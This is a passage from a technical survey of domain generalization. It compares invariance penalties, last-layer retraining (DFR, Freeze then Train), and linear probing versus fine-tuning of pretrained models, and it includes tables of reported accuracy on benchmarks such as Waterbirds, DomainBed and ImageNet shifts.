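| Dataset | ERM | Reweighted ERM | IRM | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 66.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
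| VLCS | 77.9 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| PACS | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| DomainNet | 40.1 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 42.4 |

DARE improves on ERM by 3.2 points on OfficeHome and 2.3 on DomainNet, but not on VLCS. These gains are useful but much smaller than those from a head fitted with test data. A user who has only the training environments therefore still can't get most of the improvement that the frozen features allow.

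IRM does much better with frozen features than when it trains the whole network. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who trained the whole network, found IRM 5 to 10 points less accurate than ERM in some DomainNet environments. Freezing evidently prevents that loss of accuracy. But reweighted ERM did about as well as IRM with frozen features, and IRM's accuracy tended to fall as its penalty weight increased. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM's gain over ERM comes mainly from giving the environments more equal weight.

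Whitening also made the best heads for different environments more alike. On VLCS, the average cosine similarity between them rose from 0.20–0.44 to 0.59–0.72, depending on the held-out environment. Yet VLCS is the one dataset where DARE did not improve average accuracy, so agreement among the training environments did not carry over to the new one.

### Last-layer retraining on balanced groups

Kirichenko and colleagues consider a different kind of shift, in which the training data contain every combination of label and spurious feature but some combinations are rare. In Waterbirds, the bird and the background match in 95% of the 4,795 training images. The two mismatched groups contain only 184 and 56 images. An ERM network's average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, was 98.1%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 74.9%.

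Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey to test whether such networks can recognise the birds. Even a network trained only on matching images reached 94% on grey backgrounds, though it scored 38.4% in its worst group on ordinary pictures. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start reached 95.5%. The first network had therefore learned to recognise birds almost as well, but its head gave the background too much weight.

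Their remedy is deep feature reweighting (DFR), a form of last-layer retraining:

1. Train a network by ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced data, then freeze it and discard its head.
2. Take held-out examples with known labels and known values of the spurious feature. Keep all the examples from the smallest group and an equally large random sample from each of the others.
3. Fit a new linear head to the frozen features of these examples, with an ℓ₁ penalty, which drives many of the weights to zero.
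4. Repeat the sampling and fitting ten times, and average the heads.

On Waterbirds, this takes about 500 balanced examples for 2,048 features. With so few examples, removing the ℓ₁ penalty lowers worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7%.

The table compares DFR with ERM and group DRO. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and the task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another.

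| Dataset | Spurious feature | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | DFR, worst group | ERM, mean | DFR, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type) | Background | 74.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence relation) | Negation words | 65.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

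DFR roughly matches group DRO, which trains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data. Retraining more of the network on the small balanced set did not help. Kirichenko and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 93.1% by retraining the last layer, 90.7% by retraining the last block of layers, and 35.6% by retraining everything from scratch.

#### Why balancing works, and what it costs

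*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) shows how a head can rely on a spurious feature even when the invariant feature is fully available. Its model has only two inputs, an invariant feature and a spurious one, both coded as ±1. Their correlations with the label are γ and ρ respectively, and ρ varies between environments. With a small penalty on the size of the weights, ERM relies on the invariant feature when γ is larger than the average ρ in training, and on the spurious feature when γ is smaller. In ColoredMNIST, γ is 0.5 for shape and the average ρ is 0.7 for colour, so ERM relies on colour.

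Balancing the groups makes ρ zero, so the spurious feature no longer helps the head predict the label, and ordinary training is enough. In the original environments the spurious feature still predicts the label, which is why ERM on frozen features failed on ColoredMNIST.

The same model also explains why DFR lowers mean accuracy. If γ is 0.55, the invariant rule has an error rate of 22.5% in every environment. The spurious rule has an error rate of 65% in an environment where ρ is −0.3, but only 15% where ρ is 0.7. A balanced head therefore reduces errors in the first environment but increases them in the second.

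### The data each method needs

Comparisons between penalties and last-layer retraining are uneven because retraining requires more information. A penalty requires only an environment label for each training example. DFR requires labels for the spurious feature itself, so someone must already have identified that feature and collected data in which it is not correlated with the label. Refitting the head on the target requires labelled data from the environment where the model will be used.

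| Method | Data for the representation | Data for the head |
|---|---|---|
| IRM, REx, Fishr | Several labelled training environments | The same environments |
| DARE | Labelled training environments | The same environments |
| Invariant-feature subspace recovery | None beyond the fixed features | Several labelled training environments |
| DFR | Ordinary labelled data | A small held-out set with balanced groups |
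| Refitting on the target | Labelled training environments | Labelled data from the test environment |

Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods for spurious correlations use group labels to choose hyperparameters, even when they don't train on them. They argue that someone who has such labels should also use them to train the head. This is a fair argument against methods like group DRO, but not against a method that selects models using only the training environments.

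It also matters whether the head is refitted on held-out data. When they refitted it on balanced examples from the original training set, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds but only 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. When they instead trained the representation without the rare groups and used those groups only for the head, accuracy rose to 89.0% on CelebA and 66.5% on CivilComments. This is probably because a network partly memorises its training examples, so their features are a poor guide to how it represents new ones. Wald and colleagues' two-stage algorithm uses separate data for each stage for a similar reason.

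Later work reduces the need for group labels. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues (2023) refit the last layer on randomly withheld training examples and automatically give more weight to those with a high loss.

### When the useful features are missing

DFR can only reweight features the network has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this limit on a version of ColoredMNIST with five classes and five colours, increasing the share of training images in which the colour matched the class. The table gives worst-group accuracy. When colour and class were unrelated, ERM scored 94.5%.

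| Images with matching colour (%) | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90 | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95 | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5 | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 77.3 |

The new head recovers most of the lost accuracy when the match is 95% or lower. Above 95%, the network's features contain less information about the digits, but the new head still reaches 77.3%, which is remarkable for a network with 0% worst-group accuracy.

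The result is worse when the spurious feature is much easier to learn than the invariant one. In another test, the top half of each image showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed a car or a truck. The vehicle determined the label. When the digit matched the label in every training image, a new head on ERM's frozen features identified the vehicle about as well as a head on features from a network trained only on the digits (61.4%), so ERM had learned almost nothing specific to vehicles. When the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, the new head identified the vehicle with high accuracy.

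Small datasets also limit what ERM can learn. Without pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, DFR reached only 53.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but 85.0% on CelebA, which is much larger. The strong Waterbirds result therefore depends heavily on pretraining.

Reweighting may also change a network less than retraining does. When shape and texture conflicted, an ImageNet network classified 21.4% of images by shape instead of texture. Refitting its head on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

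### When the spurious feature is less noisy

The spurious correlation doesn't have to be nearly perfect to damage the features. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) argue that the damage depends on how noisy the spurious features are compared with the core features, their term for the invariant ones. They study a two-layer linear network trained on data much like those in the earlier three-variable regression. Y is the core input X₁ plus noise with variance c. In training, the spurious input X₂ is Y plus noise with variance s, but at test time X₂ is only that noise.

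The best predictor in training is

αX₁ + (1 − α)X₂, where α = s/(c + s).

ERM therefore uses both inputs, but relies more on the one with less noise. Suppose the network stores only this combination, as a single feature. A new head can multiply the feature by any number, but it can't separate the two inputs. A larger multiplier strengthens both the signal from X₁ and the useless noise from X₂. The table shows the mean squared error after the best possible refit at test time, when X₁ has a variance of 10.

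| Core noise c | Spurious noise s | Weight on X₁ | Error after refitting | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.24 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 10.15 | 4 |

In the first case, refitting brings the error close to the minimum. In the second, the error is about two and a half times the minimum and not far below 14, the error from always predicting zero.

Ye and colleagues prove that this problem also occurs in networks with more features. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after refitting approaches a limit of at most 1 + c/s times the minimum. If the core noise is larger, their lower bound shows that the error can stay well above the minimum however long training lasts.

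Li's model has a similar threshold, but its two features remain separate, so retraining the head on a balanced dataset always corrects it. In Ye and colleagues' model, training blends the features, and no amount of balanced data can separate them again. Whether frozen ERM features are good enough therefore depends on how separate the network keeps the two kinds of feature.

#### Evidence from real images

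Ye and colleagues varied the noise by flipping labels. For Waterbirds, core noise is the share of labels that don't match the bird, and spurious noise is the share that don't match the background. The original dataset has 0% core noise and 5% spurious noise, which favours last-layer retraining.

One study compared classifier heads trained on the features of an ImageNet network before and after ERM training on Waterbirds. ERM training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when there was no core noise. It lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.5 points when there was 10% core noise. On images that combined objects with digits, the effect of ERM training ranged from a gain of 6.7% to a loss of 12% as the core noise grew relative to the spurious noise.

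In practice, ERM can still learn useful features when the condition is violated. In their version of CelebA, ERM training helped by half a point even though the spurious noise was 6% and the core noise was 10%. The original ColoredMNIST also violates the condition, because colour agrees with the training labels more often than shape does. Yet in Chen and colleagues' experiments, V-REx scored only about four points lower on frozen ERM features than on frozen Bonsai features, so the ERM features were somewhat worse but still useful.

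The claim that only the head is at fault is therefore too general. It holds well when the core feature predicts the label almost perfectly, the spurious correlation has some exceptions, and the network has enough data or pretraining to learn both features. A medical imaging dataset with unreliable diagnoses and a consistent scanner artefact could easily fail the first condition.

### Freeze then Train

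Since the labels are what draw ERM towards less noisy spurious features, Ye and colleagues propose choosing some of the features without labels. Their algorithm, Freeze then Train (FTT), produces m features, of which a fraction p come from the unsupervised stage:

1. Run a pretrained network on the training images and apply principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most. Keep the first pm of these and freeze them.
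2. Make a second copy of the pretrained network that outputs the other (1 − p)m features, and attach one head to both sets.
3. Train the second copy and the head by ERM, leaving the first set unchanged.
4. In the new environment, refit the head on a small labelled dataset.

The frozen part preserves core features that ERM would otherwise weaken, and the trained part adds features specific to the task. In the linear model, Ye and colleagues prove that if the frozen part is large enough, the error after refitting approaches the minimum for almost all noise levels. However, they assume that the core signal lies in the directions in which the core inputs vary most. Principal component analysis could miss, for example, a small sign of disease that hardly changes the image.

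The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after refitting the head. The last column gives results using only the frozen features, with no supervised training of the representation. These figures can't be compared with those for DFR because Ye and colleagues divide the images by background into two groups rather than four.

| Core noise (%) | ERM | IRM | FTT, p = 0.25 | FTT, p = 0.75 | Frozen features only |
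|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 93.2 |
| 4 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.6 |
| 6 | 90.8 | 91.5 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| 8 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 92.7 |
| 10 | 87.6 | 87.9 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 93.1 |

FTT's largest lead, 4.5 points over IRM, comes at 10% core noise with p = 0.25, the value used in the main experiments. With clean labels, it is slightly worse than ERM. At 10% noise, the frozen features alone do at least as well as FTT, so the whole gain there comes from the pretrained network, not from combining it with ERM. Combining the two is useful mainly because users rarely know the noise level, and FTT does well at every level. On CelebA, its average lead over ERM was 0.3 points.

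JTT and CVaR-DRO, which give extra weight to examples with wrong predictions or high losses, fell to 78.6% and 77.8% at 10% noise. Ye and colleagues suggest that many of those examples are mislabelled. The same problem could affect refitting the head if high losses are used in place of group labels.

Ye and colleagues also trained networks on three of the four environments in each of PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, then refitted the head on the fourth. The table shows the average accuracy.

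| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | FTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 91.7 | 72.4 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| OfficeHome | 76.6 | 48.3 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| VLCS | 83.3 | 64.4 | 83.5 | 85.6 |

FTT is ahead on all three, by 0.8 to 2.1 points. IRM's features remain 19 to 28 points behind ERM's, even though the new head could learn directly from the test environment, so a badly fitted head doesn't fully explain IRM's poor accuracy on these datasets. Training the whole network with the penalty, at least with DomainBed's default settings, produced features with less usable information about the label, so ERM's features were better to freeze.

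## Should a pretrained model be frozen or fine-tuned?

Features can work well on a task without being trained on it, as Ye and colleagues showed on Waterbirds with frozen ImageNet features. Large pretrained networks, often called foundation models, learn from far more varied data than one task provides. A user can freeze such a network and train only a new head on its features (linear probing), or update all the weights (fine-tuning).

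On new data from the training environments, fine-tuning a pretrained model usually gives higher accuracy than freezing it. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows that fine-tuning can give lower accuracy in other environments, even when the pretrained features suit both sets of environments.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

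Kumar and colleagues study a linear network in which a representation B computes features from the input and a head v combines them into a prediction. With squared error, the gradient for B is a combination of the training inputs, so each update changes how the features respond to directions that occur in the training data but not to perpendicular directions. The head starts from random or zero weights and adapts to the changed features. If a new environment contains inputs in the perpendicular directions, the head doesn't fit the unchanged features it receives there.

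For example, suppose the correct rule is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the pretrained network computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. A linear head with weight v = 2 then gives the right answer for every input. If x₂ is zero in all the training data, the training loss is proportional to (vb₁ − 2)².

Linear probing changes only v and reaches v = 2. Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes both v and b₁, while b₂ receives no gradient. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −1, and training stops when vb₁ = 2, so v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60.

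| Method | v | b₁ | b₂ | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | | | | 2 | 2 |
| Linear probing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning from v = 0 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |

Both methods fit the training data perfectly, but the fine-tuned model is wrong in the direction missing from the training data. Early stopping doesn't help, because the prediction at (0, 1) equals v, which rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2.

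Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the inputs in the new environment vary equally in all directions, the loss there satisfies the following bound throughout fine-tuning:

√(OOD loss) ≥ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε.

Here w\* contains the true weights on the inputs, and φ measures how far the initial head is from the correct one. The angle θ describes how the features relate to directions outside the training data, and cos θ is zero if some feature direction lies entirely within the directions the training data cover. The pretrained features have error at most ε. The bound is useful only when ε is small, because otherwise its right-hand side is negative. As the error of the pretrained features approaches zero, the OOD loss of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. But when the features are imperfect, fine-tuning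 has the lower loss in the training environments because it can correct the features there.

Imperfect features can also make fine-tuning more accurate than linear probing in new environments. If b₂ were 2 in the example, linear probing would predict 4 at (0, 1), while fine-tuning would predict 2.5, which is closer to the correct value of 2. The error in the pretrained features and the error introduced by fine-tuning partly cancel. Kumar and colleagues allow for this possibility by subtracting ε in their bound.

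The analysis suggests a compromise, linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT). In the example, linear probing already brings the training loss to zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. With imperfect features, fine-tuning still adjusts the representation, but it starts from a head that roughly fits. Kumar and colleagues' proof that LP-FT avoids distortion covers only perfect features, where linear probing alone would be enough.

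The comparison between fine-tuning and linear probing assumes that the same rule produces the labels everywhere, so the comparison involves no spurious features. Feature distortion is therefore a different problem from the reliance on colour in ColoredMNIST. A linear probe can preserve good features and still give most weight to a spurious one, as ERM heads did on frozen Bonsai features.

### The comparison on ten datasets

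Kumar and colleagues then compared the methods on ten distribution shifts. They used a vision transformer for ImageNet and ResNet-50s for the other tasks. The several kinds of pretraining included MoCo-v2, which learns from unlabelled images, and CLIP, which learns to match web images with their captions. They chose the learning rates and stopping points using only data from the training environments. The table gives the percentage accuracy in the new environment.

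| Training data | Test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, collected in nearly the same way | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, the same classes from another dataset | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| Living-17 | Other subtypes of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Entity-30 | Other subtypes of the same categories | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 |
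| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, collected in nearly the same way | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A, photographs that networks often misclassify | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| Average | | 59.3 | 66.2 |

Out of distribution, linear probing did better than fine-tuning on eight of the ten datasets. The two exceptions are the datasets that most closely resemble the training data, as the theory predicts. In the training environments, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% and linear probing 82.9%.

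The average exaggerates the typical benefit of freezing. Linear probing leads by about 18 points or more on each of DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but by an average of only 1.2 points on the other seven datasets. DomainNet is also unusual in that linear probing did better even on new sketches (89.4% against 84.5% for fine-tuning). Kumar and colleagues suggest this may be because the training set is small, at about 20,000 images.

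LP-FT had the highest average accuracy, with 85.7% in the training environments and 68.9% in the new ones. It beat fine-tuning in all ten new environments. Among the five large shifts outside ImageNet, its largest gain over linear probing was on STL, where it scored 90.7%. On the other four, the two methods were within about a point of each other, and linear probing was slightly ahead on Entity-30.

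#### Does distortion explain the gap?

To test whether fine-tuning did worse because it ran for too long, Kumar and colleagues used the test environments to choose the learning rate and stopping point for both methods. Fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for images from the training environment and 0.0167 for images from the new one. LP-FT moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009. The features of training images moved farther, as the theory predicts, but under fine-tuning those of new images moved almost 90% as far, so the results don't show the theory's sharp division between changed and unchanged directions. The much smaller movement under LP-FT is stronger evidence that the initial head matters.

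### When fine-tuning does better

Whether fine-tuning or linear probing does better on a dataset can depend on the quality of the pretrained features. In Kumar and colleagues' Living-17 experiment with MoCo-v2, linear probing beat fine-tuning by 4.4 percentage points in the new environment. When they repeated the experiment with MoCo-v1, an earlier network that was ten points less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning did better, by 71% to 66%.

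A network can also be robust without having features that distinguish the classes of a new task. *BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) trained networks to withstand 15 kinds of image corruption on a simple dataset, then adapted them to a harder task using clean images. It tested the adapted networks on clean images and on images with four other kinds of corruption. The table gives average accuracy over three network architectures. The "no transfer" column shows results for ordinary networks that did not use the robust ones.

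| Pretraining data | New task | No transfer | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 52.6 | 17.3 | 53.0 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 21.3 | 7.7 | 21.2 | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 21.3 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 24.0 |

Features learned for ten classes were very poor at separating many more classes. LP-FT was also worse than fine-tuning in these cases, so a good starting head cannot make up for features that lack the necessary information. With CIFAR-100 as the source, the features were more relevant and LP-FT did best. Where fine-tuning did best, it still scored about the same as the networks without transfer, which suggests it kept little of the original robustness.

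The largest comparison also favours fine-tuning, but for a different kind of shift. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 40 pretrained networks, six datasets, two training losses and three ways of adapting the networks, or 1,440 configurations in total. The networks trained on images with small changes designed to cause errors, and the tests added other artificial changes such as noise, blur and compression. Full fine-tuning worked best overall. Only five of the 40 networks had learned to resist such changes during pretraining, so most lacked the features that make freezing attractive. When resources for adaptation were limited, robust pretraining was the best choice. Results on artificial changes may not predict accuracy at a new hospital or in a new country.

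Medical images can be so unlike the pretraining data that some adaptation is necessary. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* that SAM, a general model for outlining objects in images, performs poorly on difficult tasks such as outlining the pancreas or spine. Fine-tuning it on expert annotations improved its performance significantly. However, the comparison is between fine-tuning and using the model unchanged, not between fine-tuning and training a new head on its frozen features.

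Almost all of this evidence comes from images. For language models, Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which linear probing did better than fine-tuning with ELMo, a 2018 model, but worse with the later BERT. That comparison measured accuracy on the training distribution, so it does not show which method is better under distribution shift.

### Frozen features in biomedical imaging

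*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization and How to Fix It* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) presents MaskGen, a method that combines frozen features with the original image to segment three-dimensional scans, labelling each point as part of an organ, a tumour or another structure. MaskGen uses anatomix, a foundation model trained on synthetic scans to produce similar features across scanners and scan types.

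MaskGen works as follows:

1. Pass each scan through anatomix, whose weights stay frozen.
2. Join the resulting features to the original image, as additional input channels.
3. During training, set randomly chosen channels to zero.
4. Train a new segmentation network on these inputs, and use all the channels at test time.

The masking matters because the new network can usually lower its training loss most easily by using the original image. Diaz and colleagues found that, without masking, the network depended heavily on the image and made less use of the frozen features. Models trained on ColoredMNIST similarly rely on colour more than shape.

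The table gives the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 100 is a perfect match. Channel dropout is a control that masks channels inside the segmentation network but uses only the image.

| Dataset and shift | Image only | Fine-tune all of anatomix | Fine-tune its decoder | Image with channel dropout | MaskGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMOS, CT to MRI | 57.4 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
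| BraTS, new MRI sequence | 38.9 | 37.7 | 39.5 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| TopCoW, CT to MRI of blood vessels | 24.6 | 17.3 | 18.5 | 33.0 | 47.8 |
| HVSMR, more severe heart disease | 63.6 | 64.6 | 63.2 | 65.3 | 65.8 |
| PanDG, new imaging phase | 25.3 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 35.3 | 46.0 |
| Prostate, new site | 83.0 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 83.6 | 84.7 |

MaskGen beat both kinds of fine-tuning on every dataset. Its lead over the better of the two was 29.3 points on TopCoW and 18.3 on PanDG, but only 1.2 on HVSMR and 0.5 on Prostate, where it was no more than the standard error. On four of the six datasets, fine-tuning all of anatomix did worse than training on the image alone, so starting from stable features was not enough to produce a robust network.

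However, MaskGen differs from fine-tuning in other ways besides freezing anatomix. It also trains a second network with 36.9 million weights, about six times as many as anatomix, and masks that network's inputs. On AMOS, channel dropout scored almost as well as MaskGen without any pretrained features. MaskGen's larger gains over channel dropout on BraTS, TopCoW and PanDG are better evidence that the frozen features help.

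Frozen features alone are a weaker option. In validation tests, MaskGen with its best masking rate beat a segmentation network trained only on anatomix features by 0.5 to 5.9 points on all six datasets. Without masking, adding the image to these features lowered the score on three datasets, so the gain depends on how the new network combines the image with the features.

Diaz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best predictor using both image and stable features always has a lower expected loss than the best one using stable features alone. But their proof compares the best predictors for each environment separately. The guarantee doesn't cover a predictor trained before the new environment is known, because the relation between the image and the label may have changed.

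### Between freezing and fine-tuning

A user can penalise changes to the features instead of freezing them. MIRO, by Cha and colleagues (2022), fine-tunes the whole network but adds a term to the loss that favours high mutual information between the new features and the pretrained ones, so the new features should retain what is needed to predict the old ones. This penalty compares the network with its pretrained state, whereas IRM and Fishr compare environments with one another. In the two-input example, a strong penalty on changes to b₁ would keep it near 1, which would force v towards 2. Pogoncheff and Beyeler's looser method matches only how similar pairs of images are to each other in the two networks. When they transferred robustness from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the method averaged 57.1%, about four points more than fine-tuning. Any such penalty can preserve only what the pretrained features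 already contain, including their spurious cues.

Another option is to update only some of the weights. The biomedical results show that choosing a block of layers is not always enough, since fine-tuning only the decoder of anatomix did little better than fine-tuning all of it. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection*, choose individual weights instead. They compute the pretrained network's gradients in each training environment, select weights with large gradients in all of them, discard those whose gradients vary most between environments, and train only the rest. They report better accuracy on DomainBed than leading alternatives, and they derive an error bound that favours updating few weights. But the bound also contains the difference between the training and test environments, which no one can measure in advance.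 A spurious feature, such as colour in ColoredMNIST, can also produce consistent gradients.

Weight averaging fine-tunes a model as usual, then combines the result with the earlier model. In WiSE-FT, Wortsman and colleagues (2021) average each weight of a fine-tuned CLIP network with its value before fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce the trade-off between accuracy in the training environments and accuracy elsewhere. In the two-input example, the equal average of the probed and fine-tuned models has v = 1.62 and b₁ = 1.30. It predicts 1.62 at (0, 1), which halves the error of fine-tuning, but its prediction at (1, 0) rises from the correct value of 2 to 2.11. The earlier model must already make useful predictions. CLIP does, because it can classify an image without further training by comparing it with the class names, a method called zero-shot classification.

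### Test-like images in CLIP's training data

CLIP's accuracy in new environments may be weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because its training data from the web probably include sketches, paintings and other images like those in the tests. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) retrained CLIP using only natural images, its OOD accuracy fell to about the level of networks trained on ImageNet alone.

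On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where Kumar and colleagues used CLIP, linear probing may have done better than fine-tuning partly because it preserved what CLIP had learned from similar images. This is consistent with their theory, which assumes that pretraining covers both the training and test environments. But the results may not carry over to images unlike anything in the pretraining data.

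Son and colleagues tested this possibility by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet and measuring its accuracy on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet in both images and class names. Fine-tuning helped less on more distant datasets, with a correlation of −0.76. On the most distant ones, every method that fine-tuned the whole network scored below zero-shot CLIP. The correlation was only −0.10 with the image score alone and −0.61 with the class-name score alone, so the trend reflects unfamiliar classes at least as much as unfamiliar image styles.

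#### A test with unlearning

Retraining CLIP without certain images takes a lot of compute, so Son and colleagues tried to remove their influence from the trained model. They trained the image encoder to make DomainNet images indistinguishable from random noise, while also training on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Zero-shot accuracy on DomainNet sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%. Average accuracy on the 33 other datasets also fell, from 51.1% to 45.5%, whereas training on the captioned images alone lowered it only to 49.7%. Unlearning therefore removed more than knowledge of DomainNet, so the drop in sketch accuracy does not cleanly isolate the effect of contamination.

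They then fine-tuned the altered model on ImageNet with several methods. CLIP-Adapter and CoOp, included for comparison, train only a small number of added weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test data | Zero-shot | Ordinary fine-tuning | CLIP-Adapter | CoOp | WiSE-FT | MIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.8 | 69.8 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 72.9 | 74.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 41.8 | 58.4 | 45.7 | 46.2 | 61.3 | 62.7 |
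| ImageNet-Sketch | 30.7 | 34.7 | 28.4 | 29.1 | 40.0 | 35.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 18.2 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 16.1 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.7 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 43.0 | 33.2 |

WiSE-FT and MIRO did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the first three datasets but much worse on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. This suggests that staying close to pretrained features is less useful when those features do not already cover the new environment. However, the type of classifier may account for part of the difference, because ordinary fine-tuning kept CLIP's text-based classifier while WiSE-FT and MIRO used an added linear one.

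Son and colleagues also tested an invariance penalty on the altered model. DANN, an older method, removes domain information from the whole encoder by training it so that a second classifier cannot tell which domain an image comes from. This lowered average accuracy on the 33 datasets to 42.5%, compared with 43.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 45.5% for the zero-shot model. Son and colleagues' own method, CLIP-DCA, lets the encoder represent an image's style but trains the features used for classification to be uncorrelated with it. They generated 4,096 images in 512 styles to teach the model about style. With ImageNet as the only real training data, CLIP-DCA raised average accuracy to 48.6%.
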